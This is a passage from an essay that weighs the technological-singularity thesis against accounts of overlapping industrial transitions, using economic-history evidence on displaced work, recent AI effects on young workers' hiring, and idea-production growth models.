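His last two items are the most original. People who write about the singularity expect vast, inhuman systems that process information and control human beings. Shalizi thinks markets and bureaucracies are already such systems, and that they treat even the people who make them up as disposable. These systems also keep expanding to take in more of the world. He calls this a "drive" because "purpose" would sound too human, and he does not think the systems are intelligent in the way people are.

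The checklist gives good reason to think that a break like the one von Neumann described to Ulam has already happened, but no reason to think that Good's intelligence explosion has, because a market that isn't intelligent can't design a more intelligent successor. The end date of 1918 is also weak, since nothing on the list stopped then and world energy use grew fastest after 1950. The change also hadn't reached everyone by 1918. In Asia, coal did not overtake firewood and other biomass until the late 1970s.

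The economic historian DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi that the singularity has already happened, but bases his argument mainly on the kinds of work people do. Through most of history, most people hunted, farmed, spun, wove, dug or built. In the richest cities, few people now do any of these things, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research or manage one another. DeLong adds that before 1800 the economy changed so slowly that a historian had to look across about 500 years to notice a difference. He thinks economic change has driven the rest of history since about 1750.

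DeLong divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, was the age of the British Industrial Revolution and opened up the possibilities. The second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to grow into. Strange Loop Canon's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, a review of his later book, quotes his reason for the boundary, which is that living standards in the rich north barely doubled in the 120 years after 1750 because population growth absorbed most of the gains. That is growth of about 0.6 per cent a year, close to the estimates for Britain.

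DeLong's stages fit the British accounts better than Shalizi's single block does, but they also weaken the case for the word "singularity". A change that takes 260 years and is still incomplete is hard to tell from a transition. DeLong describes the new world as "only half-made". In 2013, only 10 per cent of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000, and he expects the other countries to need much of this century and the next to reach that level. In a newer introduction to the same essay, he dates the singularity to 1776–1914, which leaves out most of his second stage. He adds that we may never again see such a deep change happen so quickly, which is nearly the opposite of the singularity thesis.

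### Five surges with a crash in the middle

Perez's scheme grew out of a theory of long waves. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev found that prices and growth rose and fell in cycles of 40 to 60 years. Because his theory implied that capitalism would keep renewing itself, Soviet authorities imprisoned him in 1930 and executed him in 1938, during Stalin's purges. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed the waves to clusters of innovations. Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had not demonstrated either the 50-year cycles or the clusters.

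Perez eventually gave up on waves in output. *Second machine age or fifth technological revolution* instead describes "great surges of development", in which a group of related technologies spreads through the economy and society. Each surge needs a cheap input, such as coal, oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure, such as railways or motorways. It also needs what Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm, a shared idea of the best way to organise things, such as mass production.

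| Surge | Starts | Crash and turning point | Boom that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery, iron and canals | 1771 | 1797–1801 | Britain's "great leap" |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war golden age |
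| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | 2000–03, then from 2008 | None yet |

Schot and Kanger (2016), in *Deep Transitions*, explain why the same sequence might repeat. When an old group of industries runs out of ways to grow, factory owners are stuck with their buildings, staff and suppliers, but financiers can move their money into new technologies. Early investors make large profits, and others rush in until there is a bubble. Perez calls this the *installation* period. After the crash, governments come under pressure to regulate finance and share the gains. If they do, a *deployment* period follows, in which firms with long-term plans spread the technology widely. Eventually the technology matures, and financiers start looking for other investments.

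Perez's surges overlap, although their start dates divide the period neatly. For more than a decade, the boom of the third surge coincided with the installation of the fourth. An earlier dating, which Perez worked out with the economist Christopher Freeman in 1988, also included "long overlaps". Her scheme can therefore accommodate electricity, which was already lighting cities in the 1880s but raised factory productivity most in the 1920s, during the installation of mass production.

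The installation period destroys jobs, skills and whole regional industries, and most of the new jobs come later. Perez and Murray Leach argue that most of these new jobs come from new ways of living rather than from the new industries. Suburban life after 1945, for example, needed builders, shops, banks and insurance. In their view, these jobs are not guaranteed, because they depend on what governments do at the turning point.

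The scheme's main weakness is that it is now hard to refute. Once Perez stopped claiming that surges appear in GDP, the best remaining test was their timing. Schot and Kanger point out that by 2016 the fifth surge should have been well into its golden age. The world had instead been through a financial crisis, and inequality had kept rising in several rich countries. Perez replied that a turning point can last more than a decade if governments fail to act. John Mathews, another scholar of innovation, suggested that a sixth surge based on renewable energy had already begun. Either could be right, but if a missing boom can be explained as a failure of policy or as the start of the next surge, the theory makes no firm prediction about dates.

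The surges give little support to the idea of a single accelerating process. The first three lasted 58, 46 and 33 years, counting from one start date to the next. In 1908 this could have looked like acceleration towards a singularity, but the fourth surge lasted 63 years. Four completed surges are too few to establish any trend or to rule out faster surges in future.

### What lasted from one surge to the next

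Schot and Kanger also think that Perez's surges have more in common than her scheme allows. They call the whole series the *First Deep Transition*, a set of connected changes in transport, energy, food, housing and other systems that have moved in a similar direction for 200 to 250 years. Kanger and Schot's follow-up, *Deep transitions*, lists the features that outlast any one surge, including reliance on fossil fuels, growing use of energy and materials, mechanisation, and a habit of fixing the problems of one technology with another.

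Mass production is their main example of how such a feature develops. In the 18th century, the French military experimented with interchangeable parts. In the 19th century, American meat-packers moved the work past workers who stayed in place. Between 1913 and 1915, Henry Ford's Highland Park factory combined these and other practices into one system. Firms tried to copy it in farming, food processing and housing in the 1920s, with mixed success. The Second World War, which required huge numbers of standard tanks and aircraft, helped make it dominant.

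Its later history supports their claim that each surge builds on the last. The oil shocks of the 1970s threw mass production into crisis, and some people expected a return to skilled craft work. Many firms instead adopted Toyota's "lean production", which cut inventory and improved quality but kept the assembly line. Computers and phones are mass-produced, and they run on an electricity grid that dates from the third surge.

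Kanger and Schot also cite studies showing that industrial countries have come to use similar amounts of energy and material, whether they had planned or market economies and whether they were dictatorships or democracies. This is good evidence for a common direction, because such different political systems ended up with much the same factories, fuels and waste.

The claim about fossil fuel fits the dates less well, because coal already supplied most of the energy in England and Wales before Perez's first surge began. This suggests that the surges extended the reliance on fossil fuel and spread it to other countries, but did not create it. Kanger and Schot admit that their list of features is a rough approximation, and they have not yet measured the shared rules that they think guide these systems. Schot and Kanger call the whole idea an "adventurous hypothesis".

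The deep transition combines parts of both descriptions. It is a single process made up of overlapping transitions, and it need not accelerate. The concept also explains how an early choice can limit later ones. For example, city dwellers once welcomed the car as a cure for the dirt and smell of horses, but cars became a major source of pollution and were hard to get rid of because people had built suburbs and roads around them.

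### Technologies that outlive their period

The economist Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, thinks that theories of long waves and general-purpose technologies both tie inventions too closely to growth. His main objection is that major technologies last too long to fit into a 50-year wave. Steam power lasted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 into the 20th century. Its share of the value of Britain's plant, machinery and equipment rose from 2.6 per cent in 1800 to 7.9 per cent in 1830, 11.0 per cent in 1870 and 12.8 per cent in 1907. Over such a long time, many unrelated inventions also affect growth.

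He also doubts that steam was a single technology. Newcomen's and Watt's engines used low-pressure steam, and engineers learned rules for building them. High-pressure engines looked similar but required a different way of thinking. After 1800, engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping each developed their own rules by trial and error, and improvements that worked in one industry often failed in another. Nuvolari attributes the slow adoption of high pressure in factories mainly to engineers' resistance to the idea. Crafts stresses instead that textile mills had to wait for a better boiler. Both may be partly right, but either explanation is a problem for a model in which one invention simply spreads from industry to industry.

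Economists who use the concept of general-purpose technologies could reply that high-pressure steam was a new one. Nuvolari answers that they would then need a rule for telling a new technology from an improvement, and they don't have one. Even in 1907, mining, textiles and metal manufacturing used about 71 per cent of British industrial steam power, so steam was less "general" than its reputation suggests.

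His alternative is the *development block*, the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén's term for a group of activities that stimulate one another. In Britain's first industrial revolution, the block consisted of machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron. Coal fuelled the engines and iron furnaces, better iron and machine tools made better engines, and engines pumped water out of coal mines. The parts still developed at different speeds. Most of the famous textile machines were designed for water, animal or human power, and early mechanisation came before steam was widely used. Today's block consists of microchips, computers, software and networks.

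Nuvolari therefore goes back to three long industrial revolutions. He prefers "creative accumulation" to Schumpeter's "creative destruction", because new types of firm mostly joined the old ones instead of wiping them out. In the 19th century, workshops and home production survived alongside factories and often modernised. He sees no reason to count Schwab's fourth revolution, since its technologies are all recent or expected developments in computing. Perez and Murray Leach also list artificial intelligence under the fifth surge, which started in 1971. If these classifications are right, AI belongs to a transition that is already half a century old, but it could still speed that transition up.

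Development blocks fit the long lives of steam and electricity well. But Nuvolari criticises Freeman's history of long waves for describing the links between technologies without measuring them, and Nuvolari's own proposal has the same weakness. He accepts that identifying these links and working out when they began to reinforce one another is still a largely unexplored problem. Without measurements, another historian could draw the boundaries of the blocks differently and count two revolutions, or five.

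### A history of what people use

Most of these schemes date a period by its inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2007), the historian David Edgerton argues that this is misleading, because most people at any time live and work with things invented long before. A history based on when technologies were widely used would have different dates. Steam power is the usual symbol of the years around 1800, but it mattered much more in 1900, as Nuvolari's figures confirm. Horses disappear from timelines of invention when cars arrive, yet the German army took more than half a million horses into the Soviet Union in 1941.

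Edgerton's history of use also includes the people who run, maintain and repair things, who far outnumber the inventors and engineers that a history of invention is mostly about. Schot and Kanger cite his work as an objection to Perez, because in her account a new paradigm replaces the old one. But small workshops kept producing goods in some industries even at the height of mass production, and electric cars, bicycles and public transport have each come back several times as rivals to the petrol car.

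Edgerton judges a technology's importance by how much better it is than the next best alternative, so the most widely used technologies are not always the most important. Without steam, mill owners in 1800 could have used more water wheels at little extra cost, so steam's early contribution was small by this test. This agrees with Crafts's estimates for the years before 1830.

A history of use is weaker at spotting changes that have only just started. Steam powered a tiny share of British machinery in 1760, and a survey of the technology in use that year would have given little reason to expect the changes of the next century. The same problem would arise if a few laboratories used a future technology to improve that same technology.

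### Why geologists voted against an Anthropocene epoch

Geologists have also had to choose between a single date and a gradual change, but under stricter rules. In 2000 the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name *Anthropocene* for a new period in which people are a major influence on the planet. The current epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago. Crutzen suggested that the Anthropocene began in the late 18th century, around the time of Watt's steam engine. But geologists define a modern epoch by a marker that appears in layers of rock, mud or ice around the world at practically the same time.

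A working group spent more than a decade on the question of when the Anthropocene began and settled on the middle of the 20th century. In 2023 it proposed the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference site, because plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests appears there in the early 1950s. Critics, including the geologist Philip Gibbard and the ecologist Erle Ellis, wanted to call the Anthropocene an event rather than an epoch. A geological event can last for millions of years and start at different times in different places. An Anthropocene event could include early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution, all of which came before the proposed epoch.

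In March 2024 the subcommission responsible for this part of the geological timescale rejected the proposed Anthropocene epoch by 12 votes to 4. The International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result, although the subcommission's chair objected to the procedure. The vote did not make the Anthropocene a formal geological event instead, and scientists still use the word informally.

The decision fits the idea of overlapping transitions but is weak evidence for it, because the subcommission was applying the rules for naming layers of rock. Plutonium makes a precise marker because bomb tests scattered it around the world within a few years, and it would be just as precise however gradually people had changed the planet before. The surge in energy use after 1950 is better evidence for the mid-century date, although by then coal had supplied at least half of England's energy for about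 250 years.

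## What occupation and wage records show about displaced work

Perez expects every surge to destroy jobs years before it creates most of the new ones. Occupation and wage records can show how long that gap lasted, who was worse off in the meantime, and whether new work always followed.

If technological change comes as overlapping transitions, total employment should recover after each loss of work, although some groups, places and generations lose out. A technological singularity would eventually leave human labour with little economic value, so pay and employment would fall together in most occupations and stay low. The collapse of one occupation fits both descriptions, so the better evidence is what happened afterwards to the people who lost the work, to the next generation and to pay in general.

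### The end of hand spinning

Around 1770, spinning yarn by hand probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people did it, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all women and children. Machines took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

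Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources on the work women could get. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes about local employment. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, only one had little or irregular work for women in Young's time, but half did in 1834, and none still reported any spinning.

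The new factories did not make up the loss. In 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Schneider thinks the end of spinning helps explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

Local officials wrote the parish replies after decades in which the population had nearly doubled, so work for women might have become scarcer even without machines. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The evidence that spinning work disappeared is very strong, though the number of women who never found a replacement is unknown. Many had spun in the months when farms did not need them, so they lost part of a year's income rather than a full-time job.

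Historians disagree about how well spinners had been paid. Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive compared with fuel and capital, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, collected evidence on spinners' earnings and found no sign of high wages. Allen (2020) replied in *Spinning their wheels* that they did not know how many hours the women worked, so their figures could not show whether hourly pay was high. He added that much of their evidence on daily output came from schools and charity projects. Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, answered that his account of spinners' work was ahistorical.

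Allen's point about hours is serious, since many women spun part-time. But the dispute is about why the machines were invented, not whether the work was lost. If Humphries and Schneider are right, low pay did not protect the spinners from losing their work.

### Hand-loom weavers and Engels' pause

Cheap machine-made yarn created work for the people who wove it into cloth. According to estimates by the statistician George Wood, the number of hand-loom weavers in the British cotton industry rose to about 240,000 by 1820 and was still about that high in 1830. It then fell to about 43,000 in 1850 and a few thousand by the early 1860s. Power looms increased from about 14,000 in 1820 to 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850.

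Hand weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did, so employment counts alone show no sign of trouble before 1830. A cotton weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 earned about 8 shillings in 1820, while prices fell by much less. Power looms can't have caused most of this drop, because in 1820 there was only one for every 17 hand weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Power looms later kept pay low and eliminated the trade.

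Pay also lagged behind output across the economy during Engels' pause. In Allen's standard figures, published in 2009, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so workers eventually received most of the gain, but mostly after people who started work in 1780 had died.

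In Allen's explanation, factories, machines and growing cities needed more capital than the country had, so owners of capital took a larger share of national income. They reinvested much of it, capital per worker caught up, and wages began to rise with output. Rapid population growth, which Bouscasse and colleagues blame for the pause in wage growth, made it harder for capital to catch up. The size of the pause is uncertain, because Gregory Clark's wage series shows considerably more growth before 1840.

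The end of the pause is evidence against the idea that machines make labour worthless, but it depended on people still being needed to work with new capital. Some growth models instead assume that machines can do every task.

### Telephone operators

The records for telephone operators are much better than those for spinning because they follow individual women. In the early 20th century, operators, mostly young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, replaced them with automatic switches one city at a time, mainly because manual switching became too expensive as the network grew.

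*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had switched to dial telephone service with cities that had not. It covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The timing was often close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Many women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in the next census.

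After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The table shows the effects on women who already had the job, measured at the next census, and on young women who reached working age later.

| Outcome | Women who were already operators | Later groups of women aged 16 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely | Share fell by 0.66 points |
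| Having any job | 4 points less likely (7 for those over 25) | No measurable change (+0.03 points) |
| Typical pay of their occupation, if working | About 5% lower | About 1% lower |

The losses for existing operators are clear, and were worst for older women, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job. The finding for later groups is less certain. The margin of error around the change in employment is about 0.84 points either way, slightly more than the whole loss of operator jobs, so this estimate alone can't quite rule out that no other jobs replaced them.

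Changes in other occupations make it more likely that the young women found work. Among those with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share who were typists or secretaries by 0.5. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers find new uses for workers who become available. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

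Young women entering the labour market also faced the loss of only one occupation, which accounted for about 2 per cent of their jobs, while growing offices and restaurants needed staff. Automation was slow nationally too, which Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute to the links between call switching and nearly everything else AT&T did. The case is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of one common job, but weak evidence about what happens when many occupations shrink at once.

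### Farm workers and horses

The largest and slowest of these losses was in farming, which employed about 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000. Tractors, fertiliser and better seeds let each farmer feed many more people, and people do not eat much more as they get richer. Because the decline took a century, much of it happened when farmers retired and their children chose other work. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo found in 2022 that new generations entering the labour market account for nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment in the 20th century.

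Farm horses had no such alternative. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that people would lose their central place in production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors. Clark made a similar comparison in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. He points out that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

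Economists often reassure people that they will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning a task at which they are least far behind the machines. Clark argues that this guarantees them work, but not enough pay to live on. Suppose a tractor and its driver cost $10 a day and plough ten acres, while a horse ploughs one acre. Nobody would pay more than $1 a day for the horse, and if it eats $1.50 of feed a day, its owner will get rid of it.

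For most of the 19th century, machines increased the demand for horses, because railways carried goods between towns and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The number of working horses in England peaked about seventy years after the first railways. Someone who studied the record in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that engines would not replace them. Similarly, the fact that human employment has recovered from each new machine for two centuries doesn't prove that it always will.

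In the main reply, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Horses could offer only muscle, but when engines replaced human muscle, people moved to work that needed hands, eyes, language or judgement. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee added in 2015 that people often want to be served by other people, and that people can own machines and vote. Owning machines and voting would protect people's incomes but not their work.

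The disagreement is about whether there will still be tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines while earning enough to live on. Leontief's forecast has not come true so far, since about 60 per cent more Americans have jobs now than in 1983. But the telephone operators and the farm workers' children found other work because no machine of their time could do all of that work.

### Counting new kinds of work

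If people keep moving to new tasks, new job titles should appear in lists of occupations. The economist David Autor and three colleagues tested this in *New Frontiers* (2024) by comparing successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their jobs. They estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940.

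New job titles are an imperfect measure of new work, since an old job can get a new name. Until about 1980, most new work was in middle-paid office and factory jobs, but since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation has also reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, and the creation of new work has not sped up to match.

David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured the pace of change. For each period since 1880, they added up the changes in every occupation's share of American jobs, counting falls as positive numbers. For example, if farming drops from 40 to 30 per cent of jobs and office work rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the total is 20 points. The totals have shrunk over time, and by this measure the years from 1990 to 2017 were the least disruptive since 1880. The totals should have grown if technology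 were disrupting work faster and faster.

This result fits a few large transitions, such as the move out of farming, much better than a single accelerating process. However, Deming, Ong and Summers found signs that the pace of change has picked up recently. Employment in retail sales fell by 25 per cent in about a decade, and the share of workers in science, engineering and computing has grown by more than half since 2010.

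A measure that adds up changes in each occupation's share of employment would miss one of the main effects a singularity should have. If machines took over a tenth of the work in every occupation, no occupation's share would change and the total would be zero. Overall employment is a better test of general displacement, and it shows no sign of any up to the mid-2020s. About 81 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in 2024, close to the record of nearly 82 per cent set in 2000.

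### Young workers and AI since 2022

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil describes two groups in the debate over AI and jobs. "The alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, while "the patient" expect it to gradually displace some work and assist with other work. The first view resembles what a technological singularity would imply for work, and the second resembles what overlapping transitions would imply.

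Many people now worried about their jobs had less to fear from machines in the past. In a 2026 interview, the historians Louis Hyman and Angus Burgin described professionals as newly exposed. Bryan Seegmiller, one of Autor's co-authors on new work, said in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* that earlier technologies had always affected a mix of manual and mental work, whereas AI mainly affects white-collar jobs. His research projects falling demand for clerical, technical and managerial positions. Blue-collar jobs would then make up a larger share of all jobs, though their number might not grow.

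*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the largest recent set of American evidence. It uses monthly payroll records up to June 2026 for 3.5 to 5 million people at firms that were in the data throughout, and divides occupations into fifths according to how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth also grew, by about 4 per cent, so there was no general loss of jobs.

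Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, that leaves 89 in the first group and 110 in the second, which is the widely reported gap of 19 per cent. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

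Most of the fall in young people's employment came from firms hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly assisted workers, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is much of what new graduates offer, and worse at what people learn through experience.

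*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, does not claim to show that AI caused the gap. It notes that the gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires. Part of the gap opened before generative AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation of the earlier results flawed.

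Working from home is the main alternative to AI as an explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Occupations' rankings by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. A study that looks only at AI may therefore mistake the effects of remote work for effects of AI.

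Taken separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predict a similar drop in hiring of junior workers. Moving from one standard deviation below average exposure to one above it cuts their share of new hires by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and most of the AI effect disappears. They think managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, so firms prefer people who already know the job.

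The relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, as Deming notes in the Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. This timing supports explanations other than AI for the early part of the period. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, reported in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), found lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

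Remote work is a weaker explanation for the later part of the period. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure was 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026, long after the sudden shift to remote work. It also remains when they control for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both affect nearly the same occupations. Remote work probably explains much of the early fall, and AI may explain more of the recent one. The New York Fed economists quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) also think that AI may matter more in future.

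Deming's post suggests that the two causes are connected. Remote work split junior office jobs into separate tasks that people exchanged as digital files, which made those tasks easier to automate. If he is right, two changes that began at different times have together affected the same workers, as overlapping transitions often do.

So far, experienced workers have kept their jobs while beginners have missed out, the reverse of the pattern for telephone operators. It is not yet clear whether those beginners will recover as the young women of the 1920s and 1930s apparently did. The payroll records track firms rather than people, so they can't show whether someone who was not hired as a programmer or customer service agent found a different job. The 10 per cent growth in less exposed occupations suggests that some did, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was about 2 per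 cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022.

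## What growth models require for output to run away

Payroll records show how machines affect jobs in each occupation. Few people work in research, but the improvements they produce raise everyone else's output. Machines that took over research could speed up their own improvement. Economists' growth models show how strong that effect would have to be for output to run away.

### The idea-production equation

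Many economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, proposed in 1995:

A′ = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, and A′ is the amount that research adds to it in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, but if it is 0.5, doubling the results takes four times as many researchers. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because people have already found the easy ones.

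Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

A′/A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows over time when φ is below 1, because the last term shrinks as technology improves. Growth is steady when φ is 1 and speeds up when φ is above 1. In that last case, the equation becomes the hyperbolic one that Roodman and others fitted to historical data, with B = φ − 1. The table starts from growth of 2 per cent a year and assumes that λ is 1.

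| φ | Growth after technology doubles, with the same researchers | Researchers needed to keep growth at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 1% | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.4 times as many |
| 1 | 2% | The same number |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 0.7 times as many |

If φ is below 1, steady growth in technology needs a growing number of researchers. If that number grows at a rate n, technology growth settles at λn/(1 − φ). For example, if λ is 1, φ is −1 and n is 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Human researchers can't sustain this growth indefinitely once population stops growing, because the share of people who do research has an upper limit.

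### Machines that do research

Machines that do research could restart the loop in Kremer's model, which smaller families broke, because a richer society can build more of them.

The simplest case is AI software that improves AI software. Suppose A is the efficiency of the software, the number of computer chips is fixed, and AI programs do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many programs. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

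A′ = constant · A^(λ+φ)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. For any φ below 1, this is the same as

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The left-hand side is the *return to research*, the number of times technology eventually doubles when the number of researchers doubles once. If the return is 1.2, doubling the number of AI researchers leads to 1.2 doublings in efficiency, which more than doubles their number again. If the return is 0.6, each round is smaller than the last and the loop fades out. In this model, machines able to design better machines cause an explosion only if the return to research is above 1, whereas I. J. Good thought they would "unquestionably" cause one.

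This test is strict because it holds the number of chips fixed. A feedback loop through the whole economy can pass it more easily. In an economy where machines do all the work, including building more machines, $4 of machinery might produce $1 of output a year, and people might invest a quarter of output in new machinery. Ignoring wear and tear, that economy grows by about 6 per cent a year. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much and growth rises to about 12 per cent. Growth keeps rising as long as technology improves at all, even if ideas are becoming harder to find. This doesn't happen in today's economy because most new machines need people to work with them.

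### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors compared research effort with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

These findings imply that φ is below 1, but that alone does not rule out a runaway. On a steady path, the return to research is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7 per cent a year, while chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, so the return was about 5. In the whole economy, research effort doubled every 13 years, growing by about 5 per cent a year, while productivity grew by perhaps 1.5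 per cent, so the return was about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a loop confined to chip design would pass the test easily if machines could do all the work, and one that relied on general productivity would fail it.

In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon cite a critique by Alexey Guzey and others, who showed that Bloom's conclusion depends on the measure of productivity used. Jones and his co-authors doubt that productivity grew exponentially. In their account, it rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

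American total factor productivity has risen by about 0.025 a year since 1947, on a scale where the 1947 level is 1. The growth rate was therefore 2.5 per cent at first, half that after 40 years, when the level had doubled, and about 1 per cent after 60 years. By 2019 the level was about 2.8, whereas steady growth of 2.5 per cent a year would have raised it to nearly 6.

To test this, Callum Jones and colleagues used the additive and exponential models to forecast productivity ten years ahead from each date in the record. They initially gave the additive model a 10 per cent chance of being the better one, and the evidence raised that to nearly 100 per cent. Its average squared error was less than half the exponential model's, and it also did better in almost all of the 23 countries tested. Under the additive model, output per worker can still rise by growing amounts, because better technology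 encourages firms to invest in more capital.

Callum Jones and his co-authors conclude that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. The return to research would then equal λ, which is at most 1 if researchers duplicate some of one another's work but don't make one another more productive. In that case, a loop with fixed hardware would not accelerate. But the number of researchers has risen greatly since 1947. If yearly additions to technology stayed the same, each researcher must have added less, which would normally point to a φ below zero. Jones and his co-authors accept that their model doesn't solve this puzzle, and note that official research spending covers only part of innovation.

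The additive pattern also depends on breaks, after which productivity grows by a larger amount each year. Productivity at the technological frontier appears to have grown in a straight line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one until 1930 and an even steeper one since. In the American data, the yearly addition more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950. A few step changes fit the long record well, but a series of steeper lines can also follow an accelerating curve quite closely. The evidence for additive growth is therefore much stronger for the decades within each period than for the whole 370 years. Neither model predicted the break of the 1930s, so neither would be likely to predict one caused by AI.

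### How one scarce task limits the rest

Even unlimited progress in some kinds of work need not make total output unlimited. Suppose that making a product takes two tasks, and output is the harmonic mean of the amounts completed:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If people complete 1 unit of each task, output is 1. Suppose machines take over task a, while people still do 1 unit of task b.

| Amount of task a | Amount of task b | Output |
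|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

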